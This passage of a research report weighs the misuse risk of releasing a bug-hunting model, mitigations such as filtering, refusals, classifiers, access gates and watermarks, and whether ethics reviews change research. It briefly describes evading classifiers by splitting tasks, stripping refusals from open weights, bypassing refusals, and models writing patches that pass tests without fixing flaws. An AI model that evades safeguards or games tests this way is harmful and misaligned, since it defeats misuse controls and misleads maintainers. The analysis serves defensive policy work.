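|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the release | −15 | 30 | 480 |
| Saved by gated access | −7.5 | 15 | 240 |
| Saved by help for defenders, if done first | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Saved by help for defenders, if done second | 2.5 | 7 | 52 |

If p₁ is really 50%, gated access is still the better use of an hour, but even with both measures the expected harm is 208 units, about ten times what it would be without the release. The group should then seriously consider not releasing the model. If p₁ is really 0.5%, the release makes the attack less likely, presumably because maintainers use the model to fix flaws before the gang finds them. A gate that keeps out maintainers and criminals in equal proportion would lose half of that benefit.

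So the group doesn't need a precise value for p₁ to rank these two measures, but it needs to know whether its model helps attackers more than defenders. Its test of 100 flaws shows that the model finds more of them than free tools do, but not whether attackers or defenders would make better use of the findings. Estimates of this kind may improve. Some developers and outside researchers have started to use tests of safeguards to estimate the remaining risk, according to a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

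Douglas considers six objections to the expected-value method without judging whether they succeed. One is that no scale captures everything that matters. For example, the repair group's units leave out the distress of a patient whose records a burglar publishes. Another is that the probabilities are often guesses. He thinks researchers can answer both by using the best measure they have and treating the result as an imperfect guide. If people tend to underestimate disasters, researchers can give the worst outcomes extra weight. If the calculation takes too long, they can keep it for hard cases and otherwise follow a simple rule, such as proceeding unless there is a clear risk of misuse.

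The last two objections concern what makes a choice right. If a scientist has an even chance of doing 100 units of good and, separately, an even chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value is zero, the same as doing nothing. Yet many people would think she should avoid the gamble. Others hold that harm done by someone else should count less against her. Douglas suggests adding such considerations as further weights. A group that wants to discount a burglar's crimes because it did not commit them would then have to state the size of the discount, which seems a good requirement.

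### Filtering the training data

Developers can act at several points between gathering training data and the eventual harm. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers data filtering, further training, monitoring, access control, and tests before deployment. Developers can use the test results to guide the other measures. Those measures mostly lower p₁, while strengthening defenders mostly lowers H.

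Filtering comes earliest, and its effect is usually hard to measure because few developers train the same model with and without the dangerous material. Moonshot did so for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its open-weight model of October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company noticed hacking ability rising steadily as it extended the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material scattered through general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

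Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The filter cut the share of these tasks that the model solved within three attempts from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

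The filter therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. This would matter a lot to an attacker who had to break into one particular system through one particular flaw. But a gang that can choose among thousands of victims will try another flaw, so the effect on p₁ is probably much smaller.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided further evidence by running the released model on practice networks built for testing attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new networks the released model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. So even after the filtering, anyone could download a model in November that could do roughly what the best closed model could do five months earlier.

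According to Maier, Moonshot said that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a claim about marginal risk, but closed models are a poor baseline for it. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its developer's monitoring, whereas nobody monitors a downloaded copy of an open one. Moonshot has a stronger case when compared with other open-weight models, which are a better baseline. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so a gang could already download something slightly better. But DeepSeek could use the same argument to defend its next model by citing Moonshot's.

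For an open-weight developer, filtering training data still has an advantage over most other measures because its effect remains after people download the model. But defenders who download it lose the same skill as attackers.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training costs much less than building a new model from filtered data, and it probably stops many people who would misuse a model on impulse. It is less effective against people who persist. Hashemi and colleagues got past the refusals of three leading models before asking them for malicious research proposals. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GovAI overview for policymakers, Clifford concludes that no available method is wholly reliable.

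Kimi K3 helped government testers with attacks without pushback, according to The Decoder, and further training can remove refusals from any open-weight model. A group that releases weights should therefore assume that refusal training does almost nothing to stop competent criminals, though it may deter people with little skill or motivation.

### Monitoring and access control

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch how people use it, usually with misuse classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for signs of harm. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the alarms can be false. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million requests come from attackers, and that a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging one innocent request in a thousand. It then raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred concerns an attacker. Blocking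 every flagged request would turn away thousands of honest users, and checking each one by hand would require a lot of staff. Attackers can also get past the classifier by splitting a job into pieces that each look harmless.

Access control reduces harm by limiting who can use a model. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October 2026 Anthropic had merged its two programmes for security professionals into three tiers of access to its bug-hunting models. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Such schemes grant access based on who the user is, which is often easier to establish than what a request is for, since software maintainers and attackers ask for the same things.

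A gate can let in a criminal who has stolen an approved account and shut out a volunteer who maintains an important program but has no employer to vouch for him. BlueDot warns students that a dual-use tool does more harm than good if attackers adopt it and defenders don't, and advises them to find out before they start whether defenders want it. The repair group could ask ten maintainers whether they would apply for an account. If eight say no, the 40 hours would be spent protecting a model that hardly anyone uses.

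Monitoring and access control don't work on open-weight models. The British institute estimated in July 2026 that these models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Using the two measures at the leading companies therefore gives the public a few months, and their value depends on what defenders do in that time.

### Watermarks

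Bender and colleagues asked in 2021 whether watermarking could limit the harm from deceptive synthetic text. Developers now have a way to watermark text, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), the program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two, then slightly favours tokens from one part. Readers don't notice, but anybody with the key can count the favoured tokens. If the program favours half the vocabulary each time, about 100 of every 200 tokens in ordinary text will be favoured. Ordinary text would contain 140 or more by chance less than once in ten million times.

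Google uses a watermark called SynthID in its Gemini assistant. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) reports that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a test of nearly 20 million responses. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable form.

Watermarks work best on people who aren't trying to evade them. Somebody can weaken the pattern by having another model rewrite the text, and a short message may contain too few words to test. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, because they control the software that adds it as it picks each word. Text without a watermark may therefore still be generated. Watermarks can help a newspaper or a message board spot floods of generated posts from careless senders, but they do little to protect a pensioner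 from a swindler who takes precautions. They are useless to the repair group, because an exploit works just as well with a watermark in it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

The remaining option is to help the people whom misuse would harm. The Frontier Model Forum, in a brief on biological misuse, stresses that society-wide measures have to complement technical ones. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* divides misuse into three stages, of which an attacker's access to dangerous capabilities is only the first. It also warns that measures against misuse can interfere with beneficial uses. This is much less of a problem when the measure is helping a victim.

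In software, more effort has gone into finding flaws than into fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the company's public list of flaws found by its models had 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded almost 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes. Of nearly 38,000 total findings, about 1,650 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

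Some of this criticism goes too far. The German journalist Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the list covers only open-source software. Outsiders don't see flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, so 217 is a minimum. Many of the 38,000 are only candidates. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and named this review as the bottleneck.

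The importance of the backlog is harder to judge. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, so most of the unrepaired ones may never hurt anyone. But attacks were rare partly because few people had a model that could find the flaws. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, a criminal gang can search the same programs, and every flaw that was reported to a maintainer five months ago and still isn't fixed becomes a possible way in.

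Language models can write repairs too, but that does not yet remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complicated flaws under a range of conditions. Few of the repairs met the standard for success, which was to close every known route for an attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often closed only some routes, or added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose hard cases, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, an incomplete repair that looks finished may be worse than none, because the maintainer stops looking for the problem.

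The repair group would therefore do better to spend its 100 hours for defenders on 20 flaws, checking each repair with the maintainer and then calling the organisations that have to install it. The dental practice whose software nobody updates gains nothing until that last step. Using the hours to find and report 200 more flaws might not reduce H at all, because the reports would join a queue.

### When should researchers hold back?

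All these measures apply only if the group releases something. It could instead withhold the model or a finding, and Douglas reminds scientists that there are usually options in between. They can publish part of the work, restrict who receives it, or release a model in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a useful test: whether the risky research is a necessary step towards the benefit. It criticises scientists whose work made smallpox easier to create, partly because there were other ways to warn policymakers that this was possible.

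Computer security researchers have long published flaws because defenders need to know about them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this practice suits AI research. Publication helps attackers more if they would not have found the result themselves and can use it. It helps defenders more if somebody has the resources to look for a solution, an effective solution exists, and it can spread to everyone who needs it.

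Software often meets these conditions, since one repair can protect millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI do not meet them. If a paper describes a way to write more persuasive scams, no software update can make people harder to deceive. The backlog of repairs suggests that even software now meets the conditions less well than before, because fixes exist but reach people slowly. A group that finds a faster way to produce exploits should ask whether maintainers could keep up, and delay publication if they could not.

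The case for openness goes beyond security. Other researchers can check a result only if they can see how the authors reached it, and a university with little money can study a large model only if someone publishes the weights. The British institute lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and safety research among the benefits of open weights. A hospital, for instance, can run such a model without sending patients' records to a company. Moonshot also argues that open access helps teams audit old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually.

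These benefits are real, and a group that withholds its work should take their loss into account. But they don't all require the same kind of openness. An independent laboratory can check a result with the method and a supervised copy of the model, whereas the hospital needs the weights. The repair group could publish its scores and training method, give three other universities access to the model, and still keep the weights private for six months. Hospitals and hobbyists would lose some benefit, but scientific scrutiny would be reduced very little.

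### Ten careful groups

Withholding is harder when several groups can release the same thing. Suppose ten groups independently make a dangerous discovery that should stay private. Each weighs the risk conscientiously and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The outcome depends on the most optimistic group, which is likely to have underestimated the danger.

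The 65% figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed paper, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that somebody publishes will be closer to 10%. The real chance is presumably somewhere in between.

The curse also complicates the formula for marginal risk. Each group can reason that one of the other nine has a 61% chance of publishing anyway, so its own decision to publish adds only 39 percentage points to the chance of publication. The arithmetic is correct for one group, but if all ten are persuaded by it, publication becomes nearly certain. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group should give weight to what the others would decide, even when its own judgement favours release. In practice, it can ask them. If seven of the ten think the discovery too dangerous, the other three have good reason to doubt their own judgement.

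The repair group lets a stopped release resume only if its head and an outside expert both approve. This makes mistaken releases rarer but mistaken delays more common. If each reviewer, independently, would wrongly approve 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of harmless ones, there is a 1% chance that both approve a dangerous model and a 19% chance that at least one refuses a harmless model, leaving maintainers without a useful tool. Requiring both approvals is worthwhile when a mistaken release would do much more damage than a mistaken delay, as is usually true of weights that nobody can recall.

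### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had found that the classifiers did not meet the standard it thought more capable models required. Amodei acknowledged that such delays were costly.

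The reason for the pause is the difference between p₀ and p₁. Criminals can already use older models, so improving the classifiers on those would prevent less harm than improving them on a more capable model. A pause is also easy to reverse, whereas a company that releases a model and discovers the weakness later has already helped some attackers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. That is true of Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic's safeguards don't protect people from a gang that uses another developer's model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

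One objection to withholding a model is that the company can keep using it. Its staff can use the model to write code and build the next one, so withholding it need not slow the company's progress. The public may then face a bigger jump in capability later, with less warning. A thief or a disloyal employee could also misuse the model, and defenders outside the company go without it unless the company makes an exception for them.

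Anthropic has partly addressed this objection. It continued to use one frontier model internally, but delayed full internal deployment and limited the model's use while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson also reports that the company will try waiting two weeks before it uses frontier models to train future ones, and that it has given outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. His main concern is that developers could lose control of a superintelligent system, which is a different danger from misuse.

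The pause on release prevents misuse by customers even if the company uses the model every day, because fraudsters cannot buy access to it. It protects against theft only as well as the company's security does. The objection is therefore a good reason to demand strict limits on internal use rather than to release the model.

### Who should pay?

The repair group's two measures take 140 hours. Five people each work about 1,600 hours a year, or 8,000 in total, so the measures would use less than 2% of the project's time. But if nobody sets those hours aside, a doctoral student will probably do the work in the evenings.

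Academic authors should concentrate on the measures that only they can carry out with little effort. They know what their model was trained on, and they can keep its weights on a server, write the misuse scenarios and run the tests. They can't reasonably pay to repair programs across the world, or to keep an access scheme running for years after the grant ends.

Funders are in the best position to cover the costs of mitigation. A funder can add a few per cent to every grant for this purpose, so that careful groups don't lose out to careless ones. It may also know that several of its groups are working on the same dangerous method, and can put them in touch before one of them publishes. A small fund for projects that fit no list of known dangers would help correct the neglect that Issues in Science and Technology describes in the life sciences.

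Douglas leaves open whether an expert committee or a political body should do the calculation. The two could split the work. Experts are better at estimating p₀ and p₁, but people who answer to the public should decide how many break-ins a faster repair tool is worth.

Commercial developers have a larger obligation because they profit from the models and create much of the extra work for others. Anthropic's new service offers free scans to open-source projects that choose to join. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking of findings to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. A company whose model produces thousands of reports should also pay people to check them and help write the fixes. An open-weight developer such as Moonshot can do little about misuse after release, so it has to spend its money beforehand, on filtering and on giving defenders a head start.

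Defenders already bear the largest burden in practice, as maintainers give up their evenings and victims suffer losses. Large companies can afford to protect themselves and know their own systems better than any researcher. It is reasonable to expect a dental practice to install an update it is offered, but not to fund the search for flaws in a program it bought ten years ago. The repair group could ask its funder to pay a technician to visit such practices for a week, which might prevent more harm than spending another month improving the model.

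## Do researchers plan ahead, and do ethics reviews change what they do?

A mitigation budget is useful only if somebody on the project notices that the project needs one. In surveys and interviews, most researchers say they ought to think about misuse, but fewer say they do. Universities and conferences have responded by requiring ethics statements and reviews, which clearly change what authors write. A review before funding seems to change some projects too, though most of the evidence comes from the researchers themselves. Nobody has measured whether any of these reviews reduces harm.

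### What researchers say

Between April and June 2022, Kaffee and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey of people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed it, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. At least 15 respondents therefore considered it important without often thinking about it.

The survey also covered what respondents did to prevent misuse of their own work. The most common answer, given by 31.8%, was that they did nothing. Another 22.7% chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse, but did not explain how they recognised such tasks. (Neither percentage gives a whole number of people out of 48, so both must have a different base, perhaps the people who answered that question.) Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

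These figures probably overstate concern in the field. Of the 256 people who started the survey, 208 gave up, mostly during the opening questions about themselves. People who care about misuse are more likely to finish 23 questions about it. Nearly all the respondents worked in Europe or North America. The survey also closed five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since.

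A later survey had even fewer respondents. In October 2024, van Miltenburg wrote to a mailing list of 400 to 500 researchers who work on text generation, and 23 replied. The questions were about the harms and good practices they knew of, so the answers are evidence of awareness rather than behaviour. Two respondents rejected the idea entirely, one of them using the comparison to matches and hammers. That is 9% of the sample, but people who think a survey is ridiculous usually don't fill it in, so their share of the field could be much larger. Only seven of the 23 could definitely think of topics that were ethically or legally out of bounds. One respondent suggested, as a mitigation, that nobody has to use AI. Van Miltenburg answered that other people's use of it can still affect those who abstain, such as a pensioner who receives a letter a swindler wrote with it.

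Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research, which include accidents as well as misuse. All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences, and 18 had experienced at least one, but none routinely looked for problems in advance. Ten said they didn't spend enough time thinking about the subject, and another four said they spent none. The invitation described the study's purpose, so participants were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

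### Why concern seldom leads to action

Some of the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed relied on their institutional review board, the committee at an American university that protects people who take part in studies, to check for harms. But under federal rules, these boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Stanford University quotes this passage on its *Ethics & Society Review* website to explain why it set up a separate review. A project that trains a model on public text may never go before a board.

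Doctoral students relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while several professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students. Others trusted their own good intentions. One language researcher doubted that anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news would choose the group's model. This claim about marginal risk may well be correct, but many interviewees made similar claims about their own work, and none could say when that work would become risky enough to investigate.

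The 20 researchers also lacked methods for anticipating misuse. None had used the Envisioning Cards, the Tarot Cards of Tech or any similar tool. They were short of time too, because universities reward publications and thinking about misuse doesn't produce any. One professor described machine learning researchers who start a project and have a paper written three months later. At that speed, even a short delay may make a group miss its conference deadline.

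Still, three interviewees had dropped a project or an idea because of its possible consequences. In one of these cases, a supervisor turned down a new student's proposal because it could have harmful uses. Such decisions are rarely reported in the literature, since researchers don't usually publish papers about systems they chose not to build.

### What papers on hacking agents report

Researchers who build programs that break into computers have as much reason as any to plan for misuse. In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting an agent that uses a language model to choose and carry out the steps of an attack. These agents are usually meant to help security testers.

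Happe and Cito scored every paper on eleven dimensions. They drew the dimensions from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from the rules of security conferences. For most dimensions, they recorded whether a paper addressed the matter explicitly, partially or not at all. One author coded all the papers, two language models coded them again as a check, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

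Thirty-one papers (57%) recognised dual use, counting any that mentioned the possibility, even without an example. Eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, which meant that the authors had told a vendor about a flaw, told a model's developer about a way round its safeguards, restricted their code for stated security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to attackers that use language models. Far more (91%) described some protection for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. Such protection prevents accidents in the laboratory, but a criminal who downloads the agent can remove it.

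Part of the gap between 57% and 15% comes from the different standards. If general advice such as "harden your systems" also counts as a countermeasure, the 15% rises to 33%. It reaches 70% on the most generous assumptions, which treat all unexplained withholding of code as deliberate protection. Comparing papers within the sample avoids some of this difficulty. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, seven reported a concrete countermeasure, compared with one of the 23 that did not. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

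Published papers may also understate the precautions researchers took. Suppose the five people with the software-repair model keep their weights on a university server because they fear misuse, and their paper doesn't mention the weights. The audit would record no countermeasure. It would also miss a private email to a model's developer, or a dangerous feature that a group removed before writing the paper. Happe and Cito accept this, so they treat a missing item as a gap in reporting and don't accuse anyone of misconduct.

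Some of their other findings are harder to explain this way. Twenty-one papers published their source code, and six more published the prompts that drive the attack. Nine groups bypassed a model's refusals, and none reported telling the model's developer. Reporting a bypass takes one email, and security researchers routinely report flaws in ordinary software, so the most likely explanation is that the groups did not think of a bypass as something to report.

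### Statements written at the end

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing "Not applicable", which the rules allowed for theoretical work. The statement in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 was 4,337 words long and discussed misuse in detail.

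Authors used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones, an average of 4.6 times per statement compared with 3.6. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, because an author can describe a benefit without calling it positive. Misuse seems to have received less attention than some other problems. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times across all the statements, compared with 403 times for "privacy". Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that some authors left out negative consequences or denied that there were any.

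In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. Two hours is enough for a pre-mortem, but these authors had already finished their experiments, so any risks they identified could change little more than the paper's text and its release.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and replaced the statement with a checklist that includes a question about negative impacts. The question was still there in 2026, when *ARA*, a paper on automated checks of whether research is reproducible, answered it in its completed checklist with a yes and two sentences of explanation. The 2020 requirement produced nearly two thousand statements, some of them careful, but readers cannot tell from them whether the requirement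 led anybody to change a project.

### After a reviewer objects

The best evidence on that question comes from another machine-learning conference, ICLR, which publishes every submission and its reviews, even for rejected papers. Its reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions to see what the authors had done about the concern.

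In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing relevant. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76 cases, or 17%, involved changes to the methods or procedures that the reviewer had objected to. These included removing identifying details from data, adding safety tests and changing release plans.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version after a rejection, since new reviewers would not know about them. Three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview, and one of them called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

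The 17% could be too low as a measure of influence, because it leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag and those who fixed the problem and got their paper accepted the first time. Some flags were presumably mistaken and called for no change. But the figure could also be too high, because authors revise rejected papers for many reasons and the study has no comparison group of papers without flags. The flags also cover matters such as privacy and discrimination, so the rate for misuse alone may differ. Still, twice as many authors changed only the wording as changed the work.

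### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place much earlier than a conference's ethics review. Researchers who apply for certain grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The funding programme first chooses the proposals it wants to support. At least two members of an interdisciplinary panel then read each one, and the programme releases the money only after the review is complete.

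*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year, in which it reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. The panel asked researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a further response, and eventually supported every project. Among the small proposals, researchers raised dual use in ten and panellists raised it in eight.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific measures. But the panel did not always insist on them. One team wanted to build models that interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability research, and noted that authoritarian governments could use them for surveillance. It argued that such governments could already collect the data they needed. The panellists replied that merely naming the risk would not prevent misuse, and that the team was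 assuming other datasets would be more attractive. They made some suggestions but did not ask the team to respond. Another team, which was building a sensor for stress at work, made a commitment that was mostly about what it would write. It promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, to encourage others to adopt them.

Other projects changed more. Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 small grants answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said that the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. In interviews with 16 grant holders, four named a concrete change. One was reworking a study of buildings and well-being to focus mainly on privacy, and another had changed how the project dealt with dual use. Six expected the review to shape projects that had barely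 begun. Five reported no change, and the last said that the review might have made a difference if it had come before the data were collected.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and the researchers gave it to a team that included the review's designers, although outsiders conducted the interviews. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what would have happened without the review, and a few researchers had applied because they liked the idea of it. Everyone was willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those who had passed without a further response would do so only if required.

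Unlike the NeurIPS statement, the Stanford review continued and expanded. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for artificial intelligence, reported that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Motivated misuse had come up in 61% of the projects HAI funded.

The letter includes a case that closely resembles that of the drug-discovery company whose staff had never thought of misuse. A Stanford team proposed a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples on the application form made the researchers realise that somebody could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, and the panel urged them to do more. They then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate,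 and went back to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is one case, chosen by people who run the review, but it shows the process working as intended, because the researchers found the risk before they had built anything.

### The security conferences' mandates

Computer security conferences have gone further on ethics review than machine learning conferences. One reason was a 2021 scandal over University of Minnesota researchers who had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel without consent. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues traced the rules of the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 people in the field, nine of whom mentioned this case. From 2022 onwards, three of the four conferences set up research ethics committees.

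USENIX Security then made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, which caught many authors off guard. According to Hantke and colleagues, the rejection rate in the first cycle was over 20%, mainly because papers lacked the section.

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy both require a titled ethics section in every paper. USENIX also asks authors to identify who is affected, weigh harms against benefits, and list either their mitigations or the risks they left unmitigated, but it requires a discussion of misuse only under certain conditions. Two of the other conferences give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. All six reserve the right to reject papers that do not comply.

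Less is known about how strictly the organisers use that right. At conferences with an ethics committee, a reviewer flags a paper, and one or two committee members read it and ask the authors questions. The committee then makes a recommendation, but only the programme chairs can reject the paper. The USENIX rejections show that the organisers check whether a section exists, which is much easier than checking whether the measures in it would work.

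Only 37% of the hacking-agent papers had a titled ethics section, so most would have failed the rule at the two strictest conferences. Researchers could have added one in an afternoon without changing the agent or its release. Happe and Cito therefore suspect that the gap between recognising misuse and acting on it will persist under the new rules. The two want conferences to require specific information about bypassed safeguards and help for defenders.

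### Box-ticking, expertise and speed

The most common complaint about compulsory statements is that people will write whatever gets the paper accepted. Several people interviewed by Hantke and colleagues warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the ethics section. A researcher who does that may spend less time thinking about misuse than the hour that many NeurIPS authors spent on it.

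Defenders reply that a requirement reaches people who would never volunteer. One programme chair described some of the ethics measures as "a pedagogical exercise". Ashurst and colleagues point out that 75% of authors with theoretical papers at NeurIPS wrote a statement although they could have opted out, and that one year with little guidance was not a fair test. At Stanford, an engineer told the interviewers that the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. The team made this effort because it knew that informed people would read its answer and might reply. Researchers do not have that motive when they write a conference section that nobody reads carefully.

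A second worry is that researchers will leave their own responsibility to review boards and checklists. Do and colleagues raise this concern, and their interviews support it, since some researchers had stopped looking for wider harms because they thought their board was doing so. A badly designed new review could have the same effect. The Stanford process partly avoids this by requiring researchers to propose mitigation measures themselves, and its panel reviews the projects again each year when the grant holders report to the funder.

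Reviewers may also lack the relevant expertise. In most of the 25 histories that Nishi and colleagues read, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and authors often dismissed it as a misunderstanding of their discipline. Matching papers to ethics reviewers with the right expertise would help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the 2026 review form of ICML, another machine-learning conference. On this form, a reviewer who flags a paper can indicate what expertise the ethics reviewer should have. The categories include "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact" but not knowledge of fraud or organised crime.

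Conversation with researchers can correct some of the reviewers' mistakes. The Stanford panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with indigenous communities near the ice. The researcher explained that living near an ice sheet does not mean that the local sea level changes more, and the panel accepted this. Authors whose paper a conference mistakenly flags can respond during the rebuttal period, but the discussion ends if the paper is rejected.

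The pressure to publish quickly is harder to deal with, because a conference cannot change how universities promote people, though it can set the requirements for accepting a paper. At present, a good ethics section probably helps a paper's chances about as much as a vague one. A conference could require something that takes work to produce and is easy to check, such as confirmation from a model's developer that the authors had reported a bypass.

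Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose earlier flags and explain whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the disclosure. This would make it harder for authors to abandon a promise after a rejection. Mistaken objections could also carry over from one conference to the next, though authors could at least respond to them.

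### Measuring harm

A review could change many projects without preventing any misuse, for example if most of the projects it changed would never have been misused. None of these studies followed projects after release to check whether reviews reduced misuse, and doing so would be very difficult. Suppose one project in 100 leads to serious misuse and a review halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 4,700 reviewed projects and as many unreviewed ones, while the Stanford panel took several years to review 160.

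It would be much easier to find out whether reviews change projects. A funder whose panel had time to review only half the proposals could choose that half at random. A year or two later, someone who did not know which projects had been reviewed could check whether each research team had tested its model for misuse, restricted access to dangerous parts or warned the people who would have to defend against misuse. These checks should use the teams' records and releases as well as their papers. Otherwise, the study might again measure only how well researchers learn to write about ethics from a review.

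## How accurate have forecasts of language model misuse been?

Misuse scenarios, mitigation budgets and ethics reviews all depend on forecasts of what people will do with a model. Researchers have published such forecasts since at least 2018, so some can now be checked. The forecasts were mostly right about the kinds of misuse but less accurate about timing, and few estimated how much harm the misuse would cause.

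A forecast of misuse can predict what kind of harm will happen, when, on what scale, and who will cause it. Each of these predictions needs its own score. Someone who predicted in 2019 that governments would use propaganda written by language models to swing the next election could be right about the governments and the propaganda but wrong about the year and the effect on voters.

### GPT-2

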